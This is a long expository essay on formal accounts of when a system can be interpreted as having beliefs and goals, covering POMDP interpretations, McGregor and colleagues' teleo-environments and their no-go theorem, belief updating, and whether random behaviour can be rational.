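At m = 0.15, action 1 gives the larger immediate reward, but action 2 is optimal. Action 1 makes hidden state 1, where rewards are lower, more likely, and the input that follows it is weaker evidence about the hidden state. A machine that maximised only the next reward would switch actions at m = 0.2. The total rewards for the two actions are equal at about m = 0.119, which matches the point where the machine switches.

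### The reward exists only in the interpretation

Sondik's machine receives only the inputs 1 and 2, and the rewards in the table are not part of its mechanism. An observer introduces them to explain why the machine switches at 0.1188 and not at some other value. Biehl and Virgo say that the hidden states and the rewards need to exist only in the mathematical sense. Even an action's influence can exist only in the interpretation, since a machine with no outputs can satisfy the consistency equation under a model in which its internal state affects the hidden state.

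The machine's actions only have to be optimal for the model attributed to it. As with the coin counter's beliefs, the actual source of the inputs doesn't matter. If Sondik's machine receives input 1 forever, its state settles near 0.663 and it outputs action 2 every time. The interpretation still holds, even if action 1 would earn far more in the real situation.

Biehl and Virgo contrast this with the early literature on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of when a physical system can be seen as making approximate Bayesian inferences. In that literature, the model comes from the dynamics of the system's actual environment, so the system can't have a mistaken model.

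Like Biehl and Virgo, some neuroscientists distinguish a system's model from its real situation. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, hypothesise that animals that perform badly in an experiment may be acting optimally for a different task, the one their internal model describes. In the experiment they consider, an animal moves through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears, and earns a reward if it stops close enough. An animal that overestimates its speed would stop short every time. The experimenter would count this as an error, though stopping there would be the best choice if the animal's estimate were right.

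### What the definition requires

Dennett would adopt the intentional stance towards a system when doing so improves predictions. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that the observer already knows exactly how the system works, and ask whether that mechanism is consistent with having beliefs and a goal. They admit this is a strong assumption. A programmer can often know exactly how a piece of software works, but nobody can write down the full transition rule of an animal's brain.

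The observer must also have decided where the system ends. A thermostat's output is heat if the boiler counts as part of it, and otherwise the position of a switch. Researchers have tried to derive such boundaries from the dynamics, for instance for moving patterns in the Game of Life, but Biehl and Virgo take the boundary as given. They also use only one kind of goal, maximising expected discounted reward, while noting that others are possible. Levine also starts from POMDPs but sets out an alternative that treats an agent as an active predictor instead of a utility maximiser.

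The mistake in the appendix illustrates how severe the demand for exact optimality is. If one corrects only the signs and keeps the printed probabilities, the optimal switching point is about 0.164. A machine that switches at 0.1188 then chooses the wrong action for every m between these two values. Any one of those choices reduces the expected total reward by less than 1%, but the machine no longer solves the POMDP, and the definition has no category for machines that nearly solve it.

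It also excludes nearly all randomness in what a machine does. After an input that the beliefs allow, every state the machine might enter must carry the same belief, as in the previous section. The definition assigns one optimal action to each belief, so those states must all give the same output. The sticky thermostat sometimes heats after a cold reading and sometimes doesn't, so no POMDP fits it if the model allows that reading.

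Exact updating can even disqualify a machine that makes every choice correctly. Sondik's problem has an optimal solution that needs only three internal states, which Hansen's method finds in three rounds:

| State | Output | Next state after input 1 | Next state after input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Action 1 | B | C |
| B | Action 2 | B | C |
| C | Action 2 | B | A |

If it starts in the right state, this machine always takes the action that an ideal Bayesian would take. But it can reach C from either A or B, and a Bayesian's belief in hidden state 1 would be between 0.33 and 0.37 after arriving from A, and between 0.12 and 0.14 after arriving from B. The machine can act optimally without distinguishing these cases, because action 2 is best in both and the right responses to the next input are also the same. However, the consistency equation requires a single belief for C, and no choice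 of beliefs for the three states satisfies it under this model. The POMDP whose optimal policy the machine carries out therefore does not fit the machine, though some other POMDP may.

This is a drawback in a definition of agency, because the machine has discarded only information that could never affect its actions. One could reply that the definition is meant to specify what a machine's states represent, and that C represents neither belief. An observer who sees only inputs and actions, as in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), would have no reason to treat the three-state machine differently from one that tracked m exactly.

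### Checking a POMDP and finding one

Once someone proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map, we can check the beliefs by arithmetic. The attached beliefs must satisfy the update rule for every state, input and possible next state. The three-state machine has two possible inputs in each state, so there are only six updates to check.

Checking optimality takes more work because the Bellman equation covers every possible belief, including those the machine never holds. For a machine with finitely many states, Hansen's method avoids solving the equation from scratch. First, one calculates the expected total reward for each pairing of a machine state with a hidden state, which for the three-state machine means solving six linear equations. Then one checks whether a different choice of current action, and of next state after each input, would earn more at any belief. With two actions and three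 possible next states for each of two inputs, there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations to compare. If none earns more, the machine's choices are optimal. If one does, they may still be optimal at the beliefs the machine holds, since the improvement might occur only at beliefs it never holds.

Sondik's original machine has infinitely many states, so Biehl and Virgo have to check its beliefs with algebra. They rely on Sondik's solution to show that its choices are optimal.

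Finding a POMDP is much harder because the observer has no fixed set of equations to test. They must choose the number of hidden states, every probability in the model, the belief for each internal state and the reward for each combination of hidden state and action. Each candidate also has its own optimal policy, which they must work out before comparing it with the machine's outputs. Biehl and Virgo describe what an algorithm for this search would take in and return but don't supply one.

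Inferring a system's reward is difficult even when the observer already has the correct model. Choi and Kim (2011) study this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, and sometimes also give the observer the complete policy. They describe the task as computationally intractable, because solving POMDPs is intractable, and as ill-posed, because many rewards fit the same policy. Their algorithms use approximations to make it manageable.

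Daptardar and colleagues make the search feasible by restricting it in advance. They define a family of firefly tasks that differ in a few numbers, such as how noisy the animal assumes its senses are, and train a neural network to approximate the optimal policy for every member of the family. They then adjust those numbers until the policy makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. When they tested the method on simulated agents from the family, whose true settings they knew, it recovered the settings to within the error expected from limited data. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a fit doesn't show that a real animal's policy belongs to the family, because the method returns the best-fitting member either way.

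## Can behaviour alone show that a system has a goal?

McGregor and colleagues prove that any system's behaviour is the best possible for some combination of belief and goal. If chance plays no part in the behaviour, there is even a combination for which any other behaviour would be worse. An observer who knew how each system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and who considered every possible goal and belief instead of the firefly method's fixed family of tasks, would therefore find that every system acts as if it had a goal.

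### Behaviour as a transducer

McGregor and colleagues describe a system's outward behaviour with a *transducer*, which assigns a probability to each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer, which assigns probabilities to the next output, and so on indefinitely. The output and input together determine which transducer it becomes, so chance affects only which output appears.

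The sticky thermostat, starting in "off", is a transducer that first produces no heat. After a cold reading, it turns into a transducer that heats with probability 0.95. What this second transducer turns into after the next reading depends on whether it heated, so we can describe the thermostat without mentioning a switch.

The definition looks circular because it explains a transducer in terms of other transducers, with no simplest case to start from. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the proofs, resolves this with coinduction, a method for defining and reasoning about objects that never end, such as a tree whose branches go on forever. It also proves that a transducer carries the same information as a rule that gives the probability of every sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs, where no output depends on later inputs.

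The step-by-step form is useful because each step applies Bayes' rule. Suppose someone picks one of two boxes by tossing a fair coin. The first box heats with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, so the unknown box heats with probability 0.6. If it does heat, the probability that it is the first box rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75. The unknown box is itself a transducer, and from then on it behaves as a mixture of what the first box does after heating, with weight 0.75, and what the second does after heating, with weight 0.25.

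### A success signal the system cannot see

A policy is a transducer that receives sensor readings and produces actions. An environment is a transducer that receives actions and produces sensor readings, so each can supply the other's inputs. A *teleo-environment* also produces a second signal at each step, either "success" or "nothing". The system never receives this signal. The goal attributed to it is to maximise the probability of at least one success.

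A lost hiker whose phone can send messages but not receive them has a goal of this kind. Success means that somebody learns the hiker needs help. It makes no difference whether a second message arrives after the first one has, but the hiker can't tell whether any message has arrived and so has a reason to keep sending. If each message independently has an even chance of arriving, three messages succeed with probability 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. Each term is the chance that the first success comes at that step. In general,

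chance of success = chance of success now + chance of nothing now × chance of success later, given nothing now

This goal differs from the discounted reward that Biehl and Virgo used, which adds up rewards over time. Here, further successes add nothing, and delay doesn't reduce the value of success. McGregor and colleagues consider this simpler and more intuitive, although it has an odd effect on how beliefs change.

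A teleo-environment represents both a belief and a goal, because it describes how the world responds to actions and when success occurs. The two are hard to separate, so an observer who considers a different goal is also considering a different environment. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy has a higher chance of success. As in the earlier definitions, this does not depend on the system's real surroundings.

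### An attribution for every policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* describes a teleo-environment called "doom", in which readings arrive at random and the system never succeeds. All policies do equally well there, as they would if every outcome had a reward of zero, so all of them are optimal. This proves that every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. An observer can therefore interpret any system as optimally pursuing an unattainable goal.

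In work on AI systems, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe similar cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one, a mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In another, the maze has a black hole in place of the cheese. Every route ends in the black hole, so a mouse that wanders at random perfectly pursues the goal of reaching it.

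An obvious remedy is to count only goals the system can affect. That excludes the doom environment and, probably, the missing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure that it excludes the black hole. The mouse's moves take it to different places along the way, and the observer has to decide whether this counts as affecting the outcome.

A stricter remedy would be to require that every other policy do worse. The goal and beliefs would then completely determine the behaviour, so anyone who knew them could predict every action. When a policy is uniquely optimal for a teleo-environment, McGregor and colleagues say that the teleo-environment *specifies* it. Neither the doom environment nor the black hole specifies a policy for a system that has a choice of actions.

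### Which policies a goal can specify

No goal can specify a partly random policy. The sticky thermostat, for example, heats with probability 0.95 after its first cold reading. Two variants could differ from it only at that moment, one heating with probability 0.98 and the other with probability 0.92. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss at the start, and using the chosen variant throughout, would produce exactly the thermostat's behaviour. The thermostat's chance of success in any teleo-environment is therefore the average of the two variants' chances. Either one variant does better than the thermostat or all three do equally well, so the thermostat is never the only optimal policy. The same argument applies to any other policy that ever makes a random choice.

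A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. For each such policy, the companion paper constructs a *testing environment* that specifies the policy. As long as each action is the one the policy would take, this environment produces a random reading and gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step. After any other action, it turns into the doom environment.

A system that follows the policy has a 1/4 chance of no success after one step, a 1/16 chance after two, and so on towards zero, so its chance of eventually succeeding is 1. Any other policy has some chance of never succeeding. For example, a policy that takes the wrong action at the first step has exactly a 3/4 chance of success. It can still succeed at that step, because the success signal and the action occur together, but it can't succeed later.

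The later a rival policy departs from the given one, the smaller its disadvantage, but it always does worse. Suppose there are two possible readings and a rival departs only after one particular run of three readings. That run has probability 1/8, and the chance of no success during the four steps up to and including the departure is 1/256, so the rival fails with probability 1/8 × 1/256 = 1/2048. This small difference is enough, because the definition requires only that the given policy do better than all the others.

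The figure of 3/4 could be replaced by any number strictly between 0 and 1. If success were impossible, or certain at the first step, no action could affect the chance of success. For the same reason, if the system has at least two actions to choose from, any specifying environment must meet two conditions. As long as the system follows the specified policy, there must always be some chance that success has not yet occurred, and every reading must always be possible. Otherwise, the system could take any action after success was certain to have occurred, or after an impossible reading, without reducing its chance of success.

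These conditions make unique optimality a poor sign of having a goal. The most natural interpretation of a mouse is that it wants to eat the cheese. If eating the cheese counts as certain success, this interpretation fails the requirement because it does not determine what the mouse does afterwards. A testing environment built to match the mouse's every movement meets the requirement. Dennett's lectern meets it even more easily. If staying put is the lectern's only available action, only one policy is possible, and every teleo-environment specifies it.

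### Why the authors call it a no-go theorem

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Unique optimality does not give an observer a way to distinguish systems that pursue goals from other systems by their behaviour. Requiring a policy to be uniquely optimal excludes only non-deterministic policies, and a policy can be deterministic for reasons unrelated to goals. This is a difficulty for proposals such as *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which calculates the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone.

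Before McGregor and colleagues' work, the AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued that expected utility maximisation doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, because any policy can be described as maximising something. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a utility function that returns 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does. McGregor and colleagues add to this by identifying exactly which policies a goal can specify. They also assume less than the classical representation theorems of decision theory, which take an agent's preferences as given.

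Their observer knows the complete policy. A real observer with a single finite record cannot tell whether chance was involved, because some deterministic policy would have produced the same record. For example, a policy that outputs a fixed sequence of heads and tails could match the results of a hundred coin tosses. Only repeated trials from the same starting point could reveal the role of chance.

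The theorem still allows behaviour to refute a particular interpretation. For example, firing the boiler whenever the room is cold is not optimal for a thermostat that wants a cold room and believes that the boiler heats it. But behaviour cannot refute every interpretation at once, because the observer can always make a goal consistent with the behaviour by changing the attributed beliefs, or vice versa. The same thermostat could be interpreted as wanting a cold room and believing that the boiler cools it.

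An observer who can fix either a system's beliefs or its goal in advance may therefore learn a good deal about the other. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify a system's goal. The system must observe its environment fully, maximise its utility exactly and continue to do so in new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. In McGregor's framework, assuming that the system understands each environment correctly would help, because it fixes the system's beliefs and leaves only the goal to find. New environments would not help by themselves, because the policy already covers the response to any readings they could produce.

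One can also fix the reward and use the optimal policy to learn about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers systems that choose one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, which gives *m*ⁿ deterministic policies. In almost every environment, exactly one of these is optimal, so knowing which one narrows the environment down to one of *m*ⁿ groups. An observer who starts in complete ignorance gains *n* log *m* bits of information this way. With three states and four actions, there are 64 policies, and knowing the optimal one provides 6 bits.

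However, even generous assumptions may not be enough to predict a system's next action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system maximises a known utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in its training environment. Its example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The system knows that, among ordinary patients, treatment 1 gives the desired outcome 60% of the time and treatment 0 gives it 40% of the time. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

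Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the system might have learned. Both fit everything observed among ordinary patients. Under the first, treatment 1 will work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, treatment 0 will work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. Nothing in the system's past behaviour shows which model it uses, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

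In other cases, an observer can provably rule out some decisions. This is more likely when the condition imposed in the new environment was already common in training. If nearly all the ordinary patients had already had that blood pressure, their results would be strong evidence about the new patients. Even though the observer knows the system's goal, there are limits to what they can infer about its beliefs about unfamiliar situations.

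Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that attempts to do so show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or simply food, and an observer can add further conditions without end. This is a good reason to doubt that behaviour will ever single out one goal, but a weaker reason to deny that these attempts measure anything objective, since how well a given model fits a given system doesn't depend on the observer. Virgo and colleagues take a middle position in their work on regulators. They hold that the observer chooses which norms and beliefs to attribute, but that the patterns that make an attribution possible belong to the system. The observer may also have evidence besides behaviour,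 such as a robot's design specification or a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history.

### Updating as if success had not happened

An interpretation that fits a system now should yield one that fits after the system's next experience. For internal states, the consistency equation required this, and many machines did not satisfy it. For outward behaviour, McGregor and colleagues prove that a suitable update always exists. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any action and reading that could occur without success, the remaining policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update, which they call *value-laden filtering*, uses Bayes' rule to condition on the action, the reading and the absence of success, even though the system never sees the success signal and success may in fact have occurred.

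They illustrate this with two environments, X and Y. At the first step, the system either succeeds and enters X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters Y. Its sensors can't tell the two apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y only action B brings success. The system should take action B even though X is nine times as likely, because in X it has already succeeded and a second success would add nothing.

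The lost hiker could be in this position. Suppose the hiker is on a ridge in thick fog and can't tell whether they are on the north side or the south. They are on the north side with probability 0.9. That side has a phone signal but no houses. The south side has no signal, but villagers there would see a fire. The hiker has sent one message and has time for one more action. A second message would leave the chance of success at 0.9, because it could get through only from the north side, where the first would already have arrived. Lighting a fire would raise the chance to 1.

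With ordinary Bayesian updating, the hiker would still assign probability 0.9 to being on the north side. Someone who started with that belief and had not yet sent anything should send a message, because a message would work with probability 0.9 and a fire with probability 0.1. The hiker's choice to light a fire is therefore not optimal for the teleo-environment that ordinary updating produces. With value-laden filtering, the hiker updates as if the first message had failed. A message from the north side would have arrived, so the hiker must be on the south side and should light a fire.

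The proof that this always works is by contradiction. Suppose a policy is optimal at the start, but after some action and reading another policy would do better in the updated teleo-environment. A combined policy could then follow the original until that action and reading occur, and switch to the better one from then on. By the formula for the chance of success, later events count only if there has been no success so far. The switch improves the chance of success in those cases, and in all others the combined policy does as well as the original. The combined policy would therefore have a higher chance of success from the start, which is impossible if the original was optimal.

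The argument assumes that we can combine policies in this way. It can fail if we compare only policies with limited memory, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

### Restoring ordinary updating

Value-laden filtering attributes a strange belief to the hiker, who would be certain of standing on the south side even though the north side is nine times as likely. An outside observer trying to predict what the hiker will see when the fog lifts would ignore the success signal and expect the north side.

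McGregor and colleagues show that one can avoid this by slightly changing the original attribution. Their method, *single-success truncation*, leaves a teleo-environment unchanged until the first success. After that, the readings continue as before, but the success signal never appears again. Since only the first success counted, every policy has the same chance of success as without truncation, so the same policies are optimal.

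Ordinary updating now gives the right answer. The hiker still assigns probability 0.9 to the north side, but a second message from there would no longer count as a success. Sending one has no chance of success and lighting a fire has a 0.1 chance, so the hiker lights the fire.

To show that truncation is sometimes necessary, the companion paper uses a "tricky" testing environment with two actions, 0 and 1. Until the first success, it tests for a policy that always takes action 0. From then on, it tests for a policy that always takes action 1. The best policy from the start is always to take action 0, because the second test begins only when success has already occurred. After one step of action 0, the two policies compare as follows:

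| How the observer updates | Chance of success with action 0 from now on | Chance of success with action 1 from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 13/16 | 15/16 |
| Value-laden filtering | 1 | 3/4 |
| Ordinary updating after truncation | 1/4 | 3/16 |

In the first row, there is a 3/4 chance that success has occurred and the second test has begun. Always taking action 0 then has a chance of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16, while always taking action 1 has a chance of 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16. Ordinary updating therefore favours switching to action 1, which the optimal policy never does. In the other two rows, action 0 has the higher chance. Each number in the last row is a quarter of the one above it, because after truncation the system can succeed only if it hasn't already, and the probability that it hasn't is 1/4. Scaling every policy's chances by the same amount can't change which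 policy is best, and the general proof that truncation works depends on this.

Two accounts of how the hiker's mind changes therefore fit the same behaviour equally well. In one, the hiker becomes certain of being on the south side. In the other, the hiker still thinks the north side more likely but sees no point in a second message. Most people would prefer the second account, but an observer can't tell from the policy alone whether a system updates its beliefs by the ordinary rule.

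McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always give a continuous account of a system's state of mind, but neither result shows that its beliefs really change in these ways. The updated teleo-environment is only one of many for which the remaining policy is optimal. Doom is always another, so an observer could attribute a new and unrelated state of mind at every step without contradicting the behaviour.

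### What the framework leaves out

The framework cannot rank attributions, so attributing a belief in the testing environment is as permissible as attributing an ordinary desire for food. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does will rarely if ever be useful, but their mathematics does not capture this judgement.

The framework also can't describe the form in which a system holds a belief. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a jar contains seven biscuits but does not believe that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the world, so they correspond to the same teleo-environment, and an observer using the framework can't attribute one without the other. But the difference can affect behaviour. Someone who knows how many biscuits there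 are may still hesitate or answer wrongly when asked whether the square is more than 50. Explaining such delays and mistakes would require an account of how the system processes information, which McGregor and colleagues expect will need substantial new mathematics.

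## Can partly random behaviour be rational?

The sticky thermostat sometimes heats after a cold reading and sometimes doesn't, so no goal makes its policy the only optimal one. A random policy does only as well as the average of the policies it mixes. This is also true for expected reward, so an unlimited maximiser would gain nothing from such randomness. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that in every teleo-environment, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any other policy.

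Thomas Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) gives the example of a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty junction and wonders whether to drive through. If the risk of a fine makes stopping the better choice, deciding by coin toss is worse on average than stopping. If the two options are equally good, a coin toss is no better or worse than choosing either one. Icard sets aside cases where an opponent learns one's strategy before moving, because being unpredictable then changes what the opponent does.

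The argument depends on three assumptions: the driver can carry out any fixed plan, only outcomes matter, and the chosen action is the one that happens. Random behaviour can make sense if any of these assumptions fails.

### A driver with no memory

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second motorway exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

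This leaves him only two fixed plans. If he always turns off, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. The plan he would like, to continue once and then turn off, requires him to tell the exits apart. But suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

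The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, so the best random policy beats the best fixed plan. A fair coin also beats that plan, with a payoff of 1.25.

He has to make a new random choice at each exit. If he tossed a coin once in the bar and did the same thing at both exits, he would only get an average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can be strictly better only for someone who may face the same choice twice on one journey and cannot tell the two occasions apart, so other kinds of forgetting are not enough.

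It is less clear that he should keep to this policy once he is on the road. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so when he sees an exit it seems reasonable to believe that it is the first with probability 0.6. Suppose he now reconsiders p, and assumes that any new value would also apply at the other exit. His expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

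which is largest at p = 1/3. He would want to change his plan although he has learned nothing he didn't expect. But if he assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at any later exit, whatever he does now, turning off and continuing are both worth 1.6 and he has no reason to change.

Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing but neither universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations differ between the two stages, but without paradox or inconsistency. An outside observer can avoid part of this dispute by comparing whole policies from the start of the journey. Continuing with probability 2/3 is the single best policy the driver can carry out.

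### When the attributed state cannot update

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a version with endless identical exits, in which the driver succeeds only by turning off at the second. The chance of success is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. This random policy is uniquely optimal among memoryless policies. A goal can therefore specify a random policy after all, if the observer compares it only with policies the system can carry out.

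However, the attributed state of mind no longer updates properly. After the driver continues past the first exit, value-laden filtering, the update rule that worked for every unrestricted policy, gives a teleo-environment in which turning off at the next exit is certain to succeed. But the driver still turns off with probability only 1/2. A memoryless driver who turned off with probability 0.9 would succeed with probability 0.9 from this point, so the original policy is not optimal for the updated state, even among memoryless policies.

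The general proof fails here because it relied on combining two policies. Given two policies and a history that both could produce, the spliced policy follows the first unless that history occurs, and from then on does what the second would do. A class of policies is *closed under splicing* if it contains every policy that can be spliced from two of its members. The companion papers prove that attributions can always update by value-laden filtering within such a class.

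The class of all deterministic policies is closed, because a splice of two deterministic policies is also deterministic. The memoryless class is not closed, because a splice of two memoryless policies can require memory. For example, if we splice a driver who turns off half the time with one who turns off 90% of the time, the resulting driver's behaviour depends on how many exits have gone by.

Closure under splicing is sufficient for attributions to update, but not necessary. The class of policies that may toss at most one coin in their lifetime is not closed, because splicing could turn one into a policy that tosses two. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* states, without a formal proof, that attributions within this class still update. Any updated problem has a deterministic solution, so the only splices needed are those that switch to a deterministic policy.

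Another example in the paper fails in the same way even though it has a deterministic solution, so the driver's random choices are not the cause of the failure. In the smallest version of this example, the system receives a reading of 1 or 2 at random at each step. It must begin with a special "start" action and then copy the previous reading at every later step. Each step after the first has a 1/2 chance of success if the previous reading was 1 and a 1/4 chance if it was 2. Using the start action again leads to one final step with a 1/2 chance of success, and any other mistake makes success impossible.

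A system with two memory states needs one of them for the start action, so it cannot copy both readings reliably. Its best policy copies every 2 and responds to every 1 with the start action, which succeeds with probability 0.8. (The paper's general formula gives the policy that copies every 1 instead, but that policy succeeds with probability only 0.75 in this version.) After the opening, the start action is no longer needed. A two-state policy that copied every 2, and copied each 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise took the start action, would then succeed with probability 0.997. The policy that was best at the start is therefore no longer best, even though it is deterministic.

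### Randomness as a substitute for memory

Randomness can also help a system that has some memory. Icard describes a two-state machine that watches a coin being flipped and guesses which of two equally likely kinds it is. One kind lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. The best deterministic machine guesses "99%" until the first tails and "90%" from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, so after 500 flips the machine does little better than chance.

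The electrical engineers Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover showed in the early 1970s how a random machine can avoid this. It also switches to "90%" after tails, but each later heads returns it to "99%" with a probability of about 0.03. This small probability substitutes for a counter, which the machine doesn't have enough memory to keep. The machine is right about 77% of the time, however long the sequence.

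This machine makes the best use of two states, but those states cannot represent changing beliefs about the coin. From the "90%" state, heads can lead to either state. Under the model with two coins, the consistency equation therefore requires both states to represent the same belief, and that belief must stay the same after heads. Only certainty about which coin is in use meets this condition. An observer can explain the machine's design as the best solution under limited memory, but cannot explain its individual moves as Bayesian updates.

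### When randomness is part of the reward

Another way to make random behaviour optimal is to change what the system maximises. Suppose it has a default policy, and departing from the default is costly. The default might be to choose every action equally often, and the cost might represent the effort of control. Let q(a) be the probability of action a under the default, π(a) its probability under the system's policy and r(a) its reward. The system maximises

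(the sum, over every a, of π(a) × r(a)) − τ × (the sum, over every a, of π(a) × log(π(a) ÷ q(a)))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the default. The number τ, called the *temperature*, sets the weight of this penalty. If the default is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for *entropy*, a standard measure of unpredictability.

To find the best policy, multiply each default probability by exp(r(a) ÷ τ) and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

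π*(a) = q(a) × exp(r(a) ÷ τ) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of q(a) × exp(r(a) ÷ τ) over every action. Solving this equation for r(a) and substituting the answer into the objective gives

value of π = τ × log Z − τ × (the KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

An observer can also run this calculation backwards. Take any policy π that uses the same actions as the default, and attribute to the system the reward

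r(a) = τ × log(π(a) ÷ q(a))

Reweighting the default by this reward gives back π exactly. For example, suppose a system goes left 70% of the time and right 30%. With a uniform default and a temperature of 1, the reward is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.34, for left and ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or about −0.51, for right. The two rewards differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With these rewards, the 70/30 policy scores 0, a fair coin scores about −0.09 and always going left scores about −0.36.

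The attribution is automatic because the reward is the policy written on a logarithmic scale. This construction resembles the testing environment that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, but it also works for random policies. If the default allows actions that a deterministic policy never takes, that policy fits only as a limiting case, because those actions would need infinitely negative rewards.

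The same construction works for behaviour over time if the observer sets a separate reward for each action after each history. These rewards don't depend on any hidden state, so the system could believe almost anything about its surroundings.

The size of the preference also depends on which default and temperature the observer chooses. With a temperature of 2, the gap between left and right doubles to about 1.69. If the default is itself 70/30, the gap is zero and the system has no preference. The attribution is substantial only if the observer has independent reasons for the default and the temperature, or requires the same rewards to explain other choices. Suppose a third option appears that is worth as much as left. With a uniform default and the old rewards, the system should now choose left and the new option about 41% of the time each, and right about 18% of the time, a prediction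 that its behaviour could contradict.

Rewarding randomness also departs from ordinary expected utility theory, which values a coin toss between two options at the average of their values. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) examines several justifications for choosing at random and concludes that it is hard to make sense of the practice without facing difficult consequences.

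### Mistakes and changing desires

The 70/30 system might instead prefer left and sometimes go right by mistake. A common model of such mistakes, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of each action a proportional to exp(r(a) ÷ τ). Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, and a higher temperature τ makes mistakes more common. This is the same formula as the penalty model with a uniform default, so it also gives a reward gap of 0.85. But because going right is now a mistake, the system loses an average of 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25, per choice compared with always going left, whereas under the penalty model 70/30 was the best it could do.

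Changing desires can produce the same frequencies. In one model, left and right each have an alarm that rings after a random time, and the system takes the option whose alarm rings first. If the alarms have constant rates of 7 per hour for left and 3 per hour for right, left comes first 70% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, an earlier alarm corresponds to a higher momentary reward, made up of a fixed part and a random part. The system always chooses what it wants most at that moment, and only its wants are random. Economists call this a *random utility* model. Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) derives the formula for these frequencies, known as softmax, both from random utility and from the cost of information.

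The effects of limited memory can also look like changing desires. *Learning, Limited Memory, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) studies agents who base each decision on a random sample of their past experiences, and shows that they can settle into the same random choices that random utility models produce. An observer who knows only how often the system goes left therefore can't tell whether it forgets, changes its mind, makes mistakes or likes variety.

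One way to separate these explanations is to offer the system a device that always takes it left. A system that goes right by mistake should accept, because the device saves it 0.25 per choice. A system that values variety should refuse, and so should one whose desires change, because the device would stop it from going right when it wanted to. If the penalty represents the effort of control, the system should accept a device that removes the effort. But accepting the device is also a choice, so an observer could protect a favourite explanation by calling it another mistake. The test works only if the observer specifies the rewards and the model of mistakes beforehand and keeps to them.

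Raising the stakes can distinguish Boltzmann mistakes from mechanical faults. The sticky thermostat fails to heat after 5% of cold readings, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 19, about 2.94, at a Boltzmann temperature of 1. If a warm room became twice as important, this gap would double, and the Boltzmann model would predict failures after only about 0.3% of cold readings. A worn switch would still fail after 5% of them. Raising the stakes would not distinguish Boltzmann mistakes from a reward for randomness, because both models predict the same change.

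An experimenter can also vary how much memory a task requires. Icard discusses a 1993 experiment by Armando Machado, in which pigeons pecked a left or a right key and earned more food the more evenly they produced every short sequence of pecks. A bird can balance single pecks by alternating keys, and the pigeons learned to do this. It can balance pairs by repeating left, left, right, right, which they also learned, with slightly more difficulty. Balancing triples this way requires a repeating pattern of eight pecks, and none of the pigeons found it. Almost all of them instead came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses, which also balances triples in the long run.

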